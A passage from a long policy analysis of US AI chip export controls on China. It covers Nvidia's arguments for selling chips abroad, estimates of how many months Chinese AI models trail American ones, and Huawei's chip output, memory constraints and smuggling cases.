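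In China the premise is closer to the truth, since Huawei is based there and Beijing wants it to succeed. Patel thought Huang was contradicting himself by saying both that Nvidia would win in China because its chips are better and that China would do just as well without them. Huang replied that people without a better choice take the only one they have. That explains which brand a Chinese lab would buy, but not how much computing power it would end up with, which was Patel's point. When Patel pressed him on the downside of giving Chinese labs more computing power, Huang said, "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?"

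Huang's fuller answer was that China already has enough computing power. He said Anthropic had trained Mythos Preview on a "fairly mundane" amount of it, of a type that is abundant in China. If that is true, export controls can't stop a Chinese lab from training a similar model. They could still limit how many copies the lab runs at once, which matters for something like a cyberattack. For protection, Huang prefers that American and Chinese researchers talk and agree on what not to use AI for.

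If Anthropic is right that selling American chips to China would free Huawei's chips for export, anyone who mainly wants Africa and South-East Asia to use American technology should hesitate to sell to China.

### Money and scarce chips

Nvidia needs income to develop new chips, but it doesn't seem to be short of it. *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (Ma, 2025) reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero by October 2025. Less than a year later, Nvidia announced quarterly revenue of $96 billion, up 106 percent from the year before, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). It had also reportedly agreed to invest up to $30 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic. Nvidia's shareholders would welcome more money, but there is no sign that the lack of Chinese customers has delayed a chip.

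Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI under Sacks, had a better version of the premise. In Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), he argues that selling American chips reduces Huawei's revenue and so slows its progress. This works if Chinese buyers choose Nvidia's chips instead of Huawei's. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, extra American chips go to buyers it couldn't have supplied, and its revenue hardly changes. Krishnan's argument therefore gets stronger as Huawei's factories expand. The government has also weakened the premise by demanding a share of Nvidia's revenue from China, which, as Axios points out, takes money from the company whose growth the government wants to encourage.

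Chips are also scarce. "We have a shortage of GPUs," Huang told Patel. He said Nvidia fills orders roughly in the sequence they arrive and never sells to the highest bidder. With a fixed supply, a chip that goes to Riyadh or Shanghai is one an American lab has to wait for. Huang's first two principles then conflict, because Nvidia can't supply the whole world and also give America as many chips as it wants.

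Huang replies that American labs get the first chance to buy each new generation, so foreign buyers mostly compete for what is left. Selling China an older chip such as the H200 fits this approach. The H200 isn't made on the same TSMC production line as Nvidia's newest chips, although it still needs scarce memory and packaging. He also says that no supply-chain bottleneck lasts more than two or three years, because suppliers build new factories once they see the demand.

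The second reply works for someone who expects AGI in the 2030s, because by then the factories will exist and selling chips to one country won't leave fewer for another. But if someone expects AGI in 2027 or 2028, two or three years is the whole period that matters.

### Beijing's choice

American chipmakers can't keep Chinese customers dependent on their products if Beijing tells those customers not to buy them. In September 2025, Beijing told China's largest technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips. After Washington approved H200 sales in December 2025, Beijing discouraged state-linked firms from adopting the chips, according to The Cipher Brief. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, told the same outlet that keeping China dependent on Western technology indefinitely "isn't realistic", given China's history and decades of industrial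 policy.

Krishnan could take Beijing's order as support for his view, since a government would have little reason to ban chips that didn't threaten its own industry. He may well be right, but then Beijing will also step in whenever American sales threaten to hold back Chinese chipmakers, as the diffusion advocates want. China would allow imports while they help its labs and cut them off once Huawei can supply those labs on its own. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency.

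Huang blames the controls for much of this, saying they sped up China's chip industry and forced its developers to work with domestic designs. A commentary in Fortune (2025) makes the same argument and adds that the controls made chips a matter of national pride. It also argues that America will probably never regain its market share, even if it lifts the controls. Huang thinks it isn't too late, and told Patel that assuming defeat was a "loser attitude". If the commentary is right, though, its own case for ending the controls is weaker, because America would earn revenue from selling China computing power but gain little lock-in, which is one of the main benefits of selling.

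This objection hardly applies to third countries. Kenya and Indonesia have no Huawei of their own to promote.

### What the influence would consist of

A country that supplies the world's AI could set technical standards, collect the profits and cut off customers. Huang cites telecommunications as a warning, saying that policies like Patel's drove American equipment makers out of most of the world. Huawei won many of their customers with cheap equipment that was good enough.

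Governments remember this too, and are wary of depending on anyone. In June 2026 the Trump administration placed export controls on Anthropic's latest models, and the company shut off all public access to them (Fortune, 2026). Huang said officials should be "very specific about the risk" before imposing such controls. According to *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, the shutdown angered industry and middle-sized powers and made open models more attractive, because nobody can revoke access to a model that runs on the user's own machines. Rhodium doubts that America can lock in its lead or that governments will readily give up sovereignty for American technology.

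Cutting customers off therefore weakens Washington's influence, because buyers start paying for alternatives once they have seen that it will refuse access.

Buyers can also run Chinese models on American chips. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece says that people have downloaded Alibaba's open Qwen models more than 700 million times, and that Chinese open models are becoming the standard base for national AI projects in poorer countries. Many of these models run on American chips. Huang considers that a success because the chip layer stays American, and his third principle helps explain why he doesn't want Washington to discourage open models. A government that cares about the values or security of the model itself would consider it a partial success at best, since most of the world could be using Chinese models even if Nvidia had 80 percent of the chip market.

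Senator Tim Scott, the Republican who chaired the December hearing, said, "The race is not simply about market share" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

### Two kinds of urgency

Statements by advocates of selling American chips worldwide give little support to the claim that both sides of the dispute argue from the same urgency and reach opposite conclusions.

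| Speaker | Date | What has to happen soon | Position on AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks | 2025 | America wins 80 percent of the market within five years | None in these statements |
| Krishnan | September 2025 | America gains market share against China | None in these statements |
| Brookings commentary | February 2026 | American suppliers stay in the largest chip market | Superintelligence isn't imminent |
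| Huang, to Patel | April 2026 | The world builds its models on American technology | Accepts "critical years" for the sake of argument |
| Cipher Brief opinion piece | 2026 | America spreads AI through its economy | No single threshold is decisive |
| Huang, on X | September 2026 | Nothing in particular | AGI has arrived |
| Huang, to the Senate | December 2026 | America wins the global AI competition | None |

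Most of these statements concern a market window. Sacks also said that China was only three to six months behind, according to TweakTown's *White House AI czar says China is only 3-6 months behind*, but a close race can be urgent even if it has no end point. Krishnan told Axios that America needs a "metric for winning", and his was market share (*Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*, 2025). Sacks went further in an August 2025 post on X, rejecting predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI.

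Other advocates of looser controls deny that a decisive moment is near. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argues that critics of the H200 decision rely on superintelligence being close, while the evidence points to a plateau. That evidence is out of date, since Mythos Preview appeared two months after the commentary and Amodei reported in September that progress had sped up drastically. The argument could still hold without a plateau, but it would need another reason to think that superintelligence is far off.

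Huang is an unusual case because he says AGI is already here. In September 2026 he wrote on X that OpenAI's new model, Astra, had achieved it after training on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had been more careful, and The Next Web (2026) calls Huang's post the most unqualified such statement yet from the head of a company that large. In March, Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. A system that could do this would be impressive, but it isn't Amodei's country of geniuses, and the definition doesn't imply that whoever has it first gains lasting power. Supporters of controls might still have taken Huang's post as evidence that Washington was right to keep Blackwell chips from China.

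In April Huang came closer to arguing from a short timeline. Patel said that the next few years were critical because AI models would soon be much more capable in cyberattacks. Huang answered that if so, "we have to make sure that all of the world's AI models" use the American stack in those years. Patel asked how this would prevent an attack, and Huang said there was "no guarantee either way". He used Patel's timeline but did not connect it to the benefits he expects from selling chips, which build up over many years.

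Diffusion advocates and supporters of controls both want to act quickly, but the same news about AI timelines should push them in opposite directions. If everyone learned that AGI was 15 years away, supporters of controls would have less reason to worry about this year's chip sales. Diffusion advocates would have more reason to sell, because Huawei would have time to become a serious exporter and customers would live with their choices for longer. If AGI were one year away, the case for controls would be at its strongest, and market share in 2030 would seem almost irrelevant.

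### Lock-in on a short timeline

Nvidia spent 20 years building CUDA, which Huang says lost money for most of that time. If a country took even a quarter as long to become dependent on American chips, one that began buying them in 2026 would not be dependent until around 2031. That fits Sacks's deadline but is too late to affect who builds powerful AI in 2027 or 2028.

Better AI would also make it easier to switch chips. Patel pointed out that kernels are easy to check for correctness and speed, which makes writing them the kind of work AI learns well. Huang said that Nvidia already uses "a ton of AI" to write its kernels. An AI able to do nearly all human intellectual work could rewrite a customer's software for another chip and teach the customer's operators to run it, so the sooner such AI arrives, the less valuable a lead in CUDA users is.

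The vendors' reply is strongest for China. Chinese developers already know CUDA, so Nvidia only has to keep them using it, and every year without sales gives them a reason to stop. This is the best argument for selling China some chips, but it doesn't show that China needs large numbers of data-centre chips. As Huang told Patel, any student can do serious work in CUDA with a GeForce card, the kind Nvidia sells for video games. These cards could keep many Chinese programmers familiar with CUDA while adding little to the country's largest clusters. They wouldn't keep the big Chinese labs loyal to Nvidia, because those labs need skill in running thousands of chips together, which they can practise only on large clusters.

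## How far Chinese models trail American ones, and what the gap is taken to prove

Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese AI models from about five weeks to eight months behind the best American ones. People on both sides of the chip dispute cite this model gap and draw opposite conclusions from it. The estimates vary partly because Chinese models gained ground in the summer and partly because researchers measure the gap differently.

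### From two release dates to a lag

Researchers measure the lag in months by taking the best Chinese model's score and finding the last leading American model that scored no higher. The lag is the time between the two releases. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has calculated it for each day since 2023, using an index that combines many tests.

On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scores about 144 on Epoch's index. On July 25, Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 that scores about 145. China's best model was four months behind, which equals the smallest gap Epoch found up to the end of 2025. The largest gap was 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and the average was seven months.

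On December 1, 2025, DeepSeek released V3.2, which scored 144.6. That was no better than Qwen3, so the comparable American model was still Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the lag had grown to more than eight months. The lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, then drops at once, so an estimate made the week after a big Chinese release will usually look better for China than one made the week before.

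The scores are also imprecise. Epoch's confidence interval for that version of Qwen3 runs from 141.9 to 148.4. At the bottom of that range, the model would match OpenAI's o1, which was seven months older, and at the top it would beat xAI's Grok 4, which had come out 16 days earlier.

It is possible to convert a lag into a cost. At Amodei's guess of fourfold savings a year, a lag of seven months equals a factor of

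4^(7/12) ≈ 2.2

At that rate, a lab could spend about $45 million to match a model that had cost $100 million seven months earlier. A Chinese lab with equally good methods and a little under half the computing power of its American rival would therefore trail by seven months. If it has much less than half and still trails by only seven months, it must be making up the difference through other means, such as better engineering or copying. CSIS projected that America would have about three times as many AI chips as China at the end of 2025, which at the same rate would mean a lag of nine and a half months.

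### What DeepSeek-V3 showed

In his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, Amodei estimated that DeepSeek's V3 was close to American models 7 to 10 months older. He counted from training dates, which outsiders seldom know. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, and DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December 2024. V3 came close to the best American models on some important tasks, but Sonnet stayed well ahead on others, such as real-world coding. By release dates, the gap was six months, since Sonnet came out in June 2024 and V3 in late December.

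DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $6 million, and people contrasted this with the billions that American companies spend. Amodei objected that the $6 million covered one training run, while the billions also pay for research and for runs that don't work the first time. He said that training Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and that DeepSeek's whole stock of chips had cost about $1 billion.

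If Sonnet cost $40 million, dividing by four for a year's progress and by two for V3's lower quality, as Amodei did, gives $5 million. He called V3 on trend because DeepSeek's figure is close to this.

That conclusion depends heavily on the fourfold rate. In 2020 Amodei's team published an estimate of about 1.68-fold a year, though he says that progress has probably sped up since then and that the older figure left out some kinds of saving. At 1.68-fold, the expected cost would be about $12 million, and DeepSeek would have spent about half of what the trend predicted.

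His estimate of the lag has held up. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind. CAISI (2026) also compared V4 Pro's running costs with those of GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. That is a real but not revolutionary advantage, although running costs are only indirect evidence about training costs.

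Amodei's prediction about reasoning models was less accurate. He thought several companies could make good ones in early 2025 only because nobody had yet spent much on that kind of training, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true". Eighteen months later, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were all still close behind the American leaders.

### How testers combine many benchmarks

A single benchmark soon stops distinguishing between strong models. On one set of competition mathematics problems, all four models in CAISI's comparison scored between 90 and 100 percent, so even a large difference in ability would barely show in their scores.

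CAISI therefore uses a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, with equal weight for cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its published scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 12 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

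Epoch's index rests on the same idea but also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates models of similar ability. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) explains that the index doesn't need every model to have taken every test. The popular index from the firm Artificial Analysis instead uses weights that people choose by hand. In July 2026, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58 percent of it. scaling01 considers it a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general ability.

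News reports often give the gap as a percentage. According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent in April. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 6 percent for June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent in October.

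These percentages are little guide to how far behind a model is in time. Epoch's Edwards and Emberson (2026) report in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points. That is only about 5 percent of a leading model's score, but it is also roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

### Estimates from 2026

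Epoch's comparison of open and closed models roughly compares China with America, because nearly all leading Chinese models have been open-weight and the leading American ones closed. That may change, since Anthropic says Chinese labs have begun keeping their best models to themselves. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, describes a similar comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute, which used 70 tests of narrow cyber skills. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reports an estimate from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.

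| Date in 2026 | Chinese models | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| May 29 | Best open models since January | Epoch's index, average, from Edwards and Emberson | 4 months |
| July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK institute's cyber tests, from Clark | 4 to 7 months |
| July | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index, calculated by scaling01 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
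| July | Kimi K3 | Epoch's index, preliminary, calculated by scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| September | Open-weight models | Mozilla, from Tom's Hardware | 4 months |

People with inside knowledge give similar figures but don't explain how they arrived at them. In May, Anthropic said American systems were "at least several months ahead". Kyle Chan told a House committee in April that China's top models lagged by several months or more.

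Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on July 16, caused most of the summer's excitement. *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (Axios, 2026) reports that it led Arena's ranking for front-end coding and tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the broader text ranking. Analysts in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought it could narrow the gap to "weeks". That agrees with the Artificial Analysis figure, but the lag for the same model on Epoch's index is more than three times as long. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 still trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

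Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index had been rising by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. At that rate, an 8-point gap would take about seven months to close, but the average lag was four months. The most likely explanation is that American models were improving faster than the older trend, since 8 points in four months is a rate of 24 a year. If so, the lag in months got shorter while the difference in ability stayed large.

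Qi (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), notes that by December the Artificial Analysis top ten no longer included a Chinese model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was twelfth with 47. But Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more non-public questions. Under the old version, the same Kimi model had ranked fourth. Qi thinks the new tests may have exposed a difference that the old ones missed. That is plausible, but the drop in rank doesn't show that Chinese labs slowed down in the autumn.

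### What distorts the estimates

Developers can train for public benchmarks or publish only favorable results. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then two months old, in DeepSeek's results, but only GPT-5, then eight months old, in CAISI's. The choice of tests accounts for this six-month difference. CAISI's figure deserves more weight because it committed to its benchmarks in advance and included two with non-public questions.

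CAISI has a stake in the result, though, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which writes the export controls. When it published an earlier evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The British results are a useful check on CAISI's, and they are only slightly more favorable to DeepSeek, placing V4 Pro between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were released in August and November 2025.

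An average also hides large differences between fields. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks, but it scored 44 percent to Opus's 60 on moving software from one programming language to another, and 46 to 63 on abstract puzzles. Kimi K3's results were even more uneven. When UK AISI / CAISI (2026) asked it to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser, it never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models succeeded on about 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. These results are more relevant to the risk of cyberattacks than Kimi's coding rank is.

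Real work is harder to measure than either. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark is a product of its era, so a single set can't compare models fairly over several years. They say nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. The claim about R1 is surely an exaggeration. But if they are broadly right, then between early 2025 and mid-2026 Chinese models closed more of the practical gap than a lag in months would suggest.

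Copying American models' outputs makes the gap a poor measure of what Chinese labs could do alone. scaling01 found that Chinese labs had been improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, despite having fewer chips. Copying might explain this, but so might training for visible tests, luck, or the advantage a follower has in already knowing what is possible. The Decoder takes Kimi's weak cyber results as support for the allegations of copying. Copying would lead to weak results if American companies' safeguards block most of the dangerous answers a copier would want, but a lab that didn't train its model for hacking would get the same results.

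Models that companies hold back also distort the estimates. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, selected partners got it on April 7, and the public got the related Fable 5 in early June. A lag counted from public releases can miss more than three months of American progress. In the forum thread *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one writer put the gap at under two months because Kimi K2.6 had slightly outperformed the two-month-old Opus 4.6. Another replied that the true gap was about six months because Mythos existed in February. China could also be hiding models, and CSIS warns that Washington might not discover major Chinese advances until one or two years after they happen.

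All of these estimates measure how long ago America had what China has now. How long China will take to match America's best model today matters at least as much for policy. scaling01 projected that Moonshot and Z.ai would each need almost nine months from April 2026 to reach the level of Mythos Preview, with a range of roughly 7 to 12 months. So in July 2026, Kimi K3 could be five months behind by the first measure and its maker, Moonshot, nine months behind by the second. The longer figure is a forecast and more uncertain, but it better describes how long America alone would have a dangerous new capability.

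### Four conclusions from one number

A gap of about five months could count as small or large, and people draw two opposite conclusions from each reading.

| Reading of the gap | Conclusion | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Controls have failed | China would be about as close without them |
| Small | Controls are urgent | China is close because of gaps that Washington can still fix |
| Large | Controls are working | China would be closer without them |
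| Large | Some sales are safe | More chips would not let China catch up quickly |

The view that controls had failed spread after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Amodei responded that year by looking at DeepSeek's chips instead of its scores. DeepSeek reportedly had a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s, some legal and some bought before a ban. He argued that if the controls had failed, DeepSeek would have had only H100s. The mix of chips is better evidence about the controls than a benchmark score, but it shows only that they affected what DeepSeek could buy. Kimi K3 later revived the question, and *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described American AI policy as at a crossroads.

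Anthropic concludes that controls are urgent. It calls them "incredibly successful" and blames the small gap on loopholes and copying. It expects that closing the loopholes and stopping the copying could produce the 12 to 24 month lead it wants. If Washington did both and the lag stayed at five months, Anthropic would have been wrong about why the gap was small. Its argument can therefore be tested, even though it can seem to support controls whatever the gap, because a large gap would show that they work and a small one shows that they need strengthening.

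By late 2026 some people expected the gap to widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind, and lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes. Qi adds another cause, which is that American labs now use AI to improve their own AI. These causes arrived at about the same time, so a wider gap wouldn't show how much the controls contributed.

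A large gap can also make chip sales seem harmless. Lutnick declared American dominance in September 2025, and three months later the administration approved sales of the H200 to China, though he didn't say that one justified the other. A large gap doesn't show that sales are safe, because if China trails for lack of chips, selling it chips removes the cause of the American lead. If it trails for some other reason, the sales may be safe, but then the controls had little effect. Supporters of limited sales need to show that a particular number of chips is too small to matter, and they can't show that from the size of the model gap.

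### The gap without controls

Measuring what the controls have achieved requires comparing the current gap with the one that would exist if Washington had never imposed them. Suppose Chinese models now trail by five months. If they would otherwise be level, the controls have gained America five months. If they would trail by five months anyway, the controls have gained nothing. If they would trail by seven, the controls have shortened America's lead by two months, perhaps by forcing Chinese engineers to become more efficient.

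Epoch's data begin in January 2023, three months after the first round of controls, so they can't show how the gap changed from before the controls to after. The gap shrank from 14 months in May 2024 to about four in mid-2025, while Washington was tightening the rules. This narrowing doesn't prove that the controls backfired, because Chinese labs were starting from far behind and still had chips from before the October 2023 restrictions.

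Companies that face no chip controls have also trailed OpenAI by more than half a year. Meta can buy as many Nvidia chips as it can afford, yet its Llama 4 Maverick, from April 2025, scores 132.7 on Epoch's index, below the 136.6 that OpenAI's o1-mini had scored almost seven months earlier. Mistral Medium 3, which a French company released in May 2025, was also below o1-mini. Neither company is a perfect stand-in for a Chinese lab, since Mistral has much less money than Alibaba and Meta may have made mistakes, but they show that the Chinese lag alone can't be evidence that controls work.

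Anthropic takes the opposite view, saying that without limits on its access to American computing power, China would have had everything it needed to build AI "at par or superior to America's". Anthropic offers no calculation for this claim. Its best support is that executives at leading Chinese labs say a shortage of computing power is a chief constraint and blame the controls for it. Their testimony makes it likely that the controls slow Chinese labs, but it doesn't establish by how many months.

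Aschenbrenner's guess that controls triple Chinese labs' computing costs is the closest thing to an estimate of how much they widen the gap. At his assumed rate of progress, a factor of three amounts to about six months. Subtracting that from this year's estimates of four to eight months leaves China somewhere between two months ahead and two months behind in a world without controls, which would support Anthropic. At Amodei's slower rate of fourfold a year, the same factor amounts to nine and a half months, and China would be ahead on every estimate. That seems doubtful, since Chinese labs would still have had less money. The doubtful result suggests that the factor of three is too high or that copying has cancelled part of the controls' effect. A better estimate would require working out how many chips each Chinese lab would have bought without controls and what it would have done with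 them.

In CSIS's paper on the compute gap, Harithas argues that national compute totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one leading lab. He thought it could match the largest American clusters of early 2025, at about 100,000 chips, and perhaps keep up as they grew to several hundred thousand. In his view, the controls would have a marked effect only when a single model needed millions of chips, around 2030. If he is right, one should expect a small gap between Chinese and American models in 2026 even if the controls eventually succeed.

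## China's access to computing power: own production, smuggling and rented chips

The case for controls depends on the claim that China can get millions of advanced chips only if the controls fail. Without a US licence, China can still make its own chips, smuggle American ones or rent them in other countries. Chinese factories will supply very few chips by American standards before 2028. Smuggled and rented chips are much harder to count, and they matter most to anyone who expects powerful AI by 2028.

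### Where the 4 percent comes from

Anthropic's essay on 2028 cites the best-known estimates of Huawei's chip production, which put its total computing power at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. McGuire first calculated these figures in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published after the Trump administration announced the H200 sales in December 2025. He multiplied the performance of each chip, as given in the two companies' roadmaps, by the number he expected the company to make. Because estimates of Huawei's output varied widely, he calculated a median case and a high case.

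| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei's chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, median case | about 2.5% | under 3% | 1% |
| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

Anthropic's figures are from the high case, the one most favorable to Huawei, though Anthropic doesn't mention this in its essay. In that case Huawei's share falls even as its output doubles every year, because Nvidia also increases production and improves its chips faster. McGuire expected Nvidia's best chip to be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by late 2027.

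McGuire helped to design the controls, so a separate estimate is useful. Epoch AI worked out how many chips Huawei could supply with memory in 2026 and arrived at 1.5 million, halfway between McGuire's two cases. It put Huawei's 2025 output at 800,000, which McGuire had treated as an extreme assumption. McGuire's median case was therefore too low, but the conclusion hardly changes. Converted into H100s, Epoch's estimate for 2026 is 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia:

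880,000 / 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8%

Even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty range, Huawei's share reaches only 6 percent.

### Lithography and memory

SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's newer chips, has no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it prints the finest layers in several passes on older equipment, which is slower and more error-prone. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next generation, Rubin. CSIS described reports that Huawei was testing its own extreme ultraviolet machine and hoped for volume production by 2027. Epoch AI thinks Chinese machines of this kind probably won't arrive until after 2030.

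Huawei could compensate by using bigger pieces of silicon, but a bigger piece is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the usable share is

usable share = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

In an example from Epoch, 70 percent of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres come out usable. At the same defect rate, only 12 percent of pieces measuring 800 square millimetres would work, and Nvidia's Blackwell uses two pieces of about that size. Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, contains two pieces of about 665 square millimetres, while its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. The smaller pieces probably explain why the new chip has less processing power than the old one.

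Memory is an even tighter limit for now. The strongest AI chips have stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. Chinese companies bought roughly 13 million of these stacks before the American restrictions of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026.

| Huawei chip, 2026 | Source of memory | Epoch's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
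| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

About a third of the year's chips therefore depend on foreign memory. Half have no HBM, and Huawei designed them mainly for the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's prompt, when memory speed matters less. The figures for smuggled memory are the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch looked at two distributors of Samsung memory that allegedly supply smugglers, treated any unusual rise in their revenue as sales of smuggled memory, and divided that amount by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. Epoch calls the result highly speculative.

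Using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei could produce the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output that year. Its share of total memory bandwidth would be about 3 percent, so it would do somewhat better at running models than at training them. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get at home, worth more than $40 billion, its output would reach 11 percent of Nvidia's. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei might make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

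These forecasts support the premise about China's own production for anyone who expects AGI this decade. They provide little evidence about 2035 to 2040, when Amodei thought China would probably catch up.

### Training on Huawei's chips

Huawei's chips also perform worse than their specifications suggest. The Ascend 910C comes close to the H100 in processing power on paper, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction*, but McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers measured it at 60 percent of the H100's performance. Tom's Hardware finds that Chinese chips are starting to compete for inference but still fall short for training. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

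However, Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion weights, on about 6,000 Ascend chips, and that the model performed about as well as DeepSeek's R1. So the chips can train a strong model. But Huawei's engineers know the chips better than anyone else, and the cluster was small compared with xAI's in Memphis, which has 100,000 chips. In larger clusters, chips spend more time waiting for data from one another, and the software matters more.

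Epoch AI expects Huawei's software to improve as more Chinese labs use it, because each large project exposes faults that Huawei can fix. Export controls encourage labs to use it by leaving them with fewer alternatives. For now, the labs choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

### Smuggled chips

A typical smuggler sets up a company in a country where it can buy American chips, orders servers for a data centre there, and sends them on to China. Nobody has a reliable total for smuggled chips, and CSIS left them out of its count of China's stock because they were too hard to quantify.

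The known cases give some sense of scale. Anthropic cites a case in which federal prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. In another case, prosecutors charged a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The New York Times traced nearly 400 servers with restricted chips to companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui (*Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*, The Straits Times, 2026). Most of those chips were H100s and H200s, but 28 were Blackwells. Universities on American blacklists have also bought Nvidia chips (Yang, *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, 2026).

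The rough conversions for the cases below assume the usual eight chips per server and a cost of about $35,000 per chip, including its share of the server.

| Case | Reported size | Approximate number of chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro co-founder and two others | $2.5 billion of servers | 71,000 | Criminal charges |
| Chinese national | 917 servers | 7,300 | Criminal charges |
| Companies in three Chinese regions | Nearly 400 servers | 3,200 | Press investigation |

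The total is about 80,000 chips, assuming that the cases don't overlap and the charges are true. That is less than a tenth of Huawei's output for 2026, measured in H100 equivalents. But the total includes only the smuggling that investigators and journalists have found, and careful smugglers are less likely to be caught.

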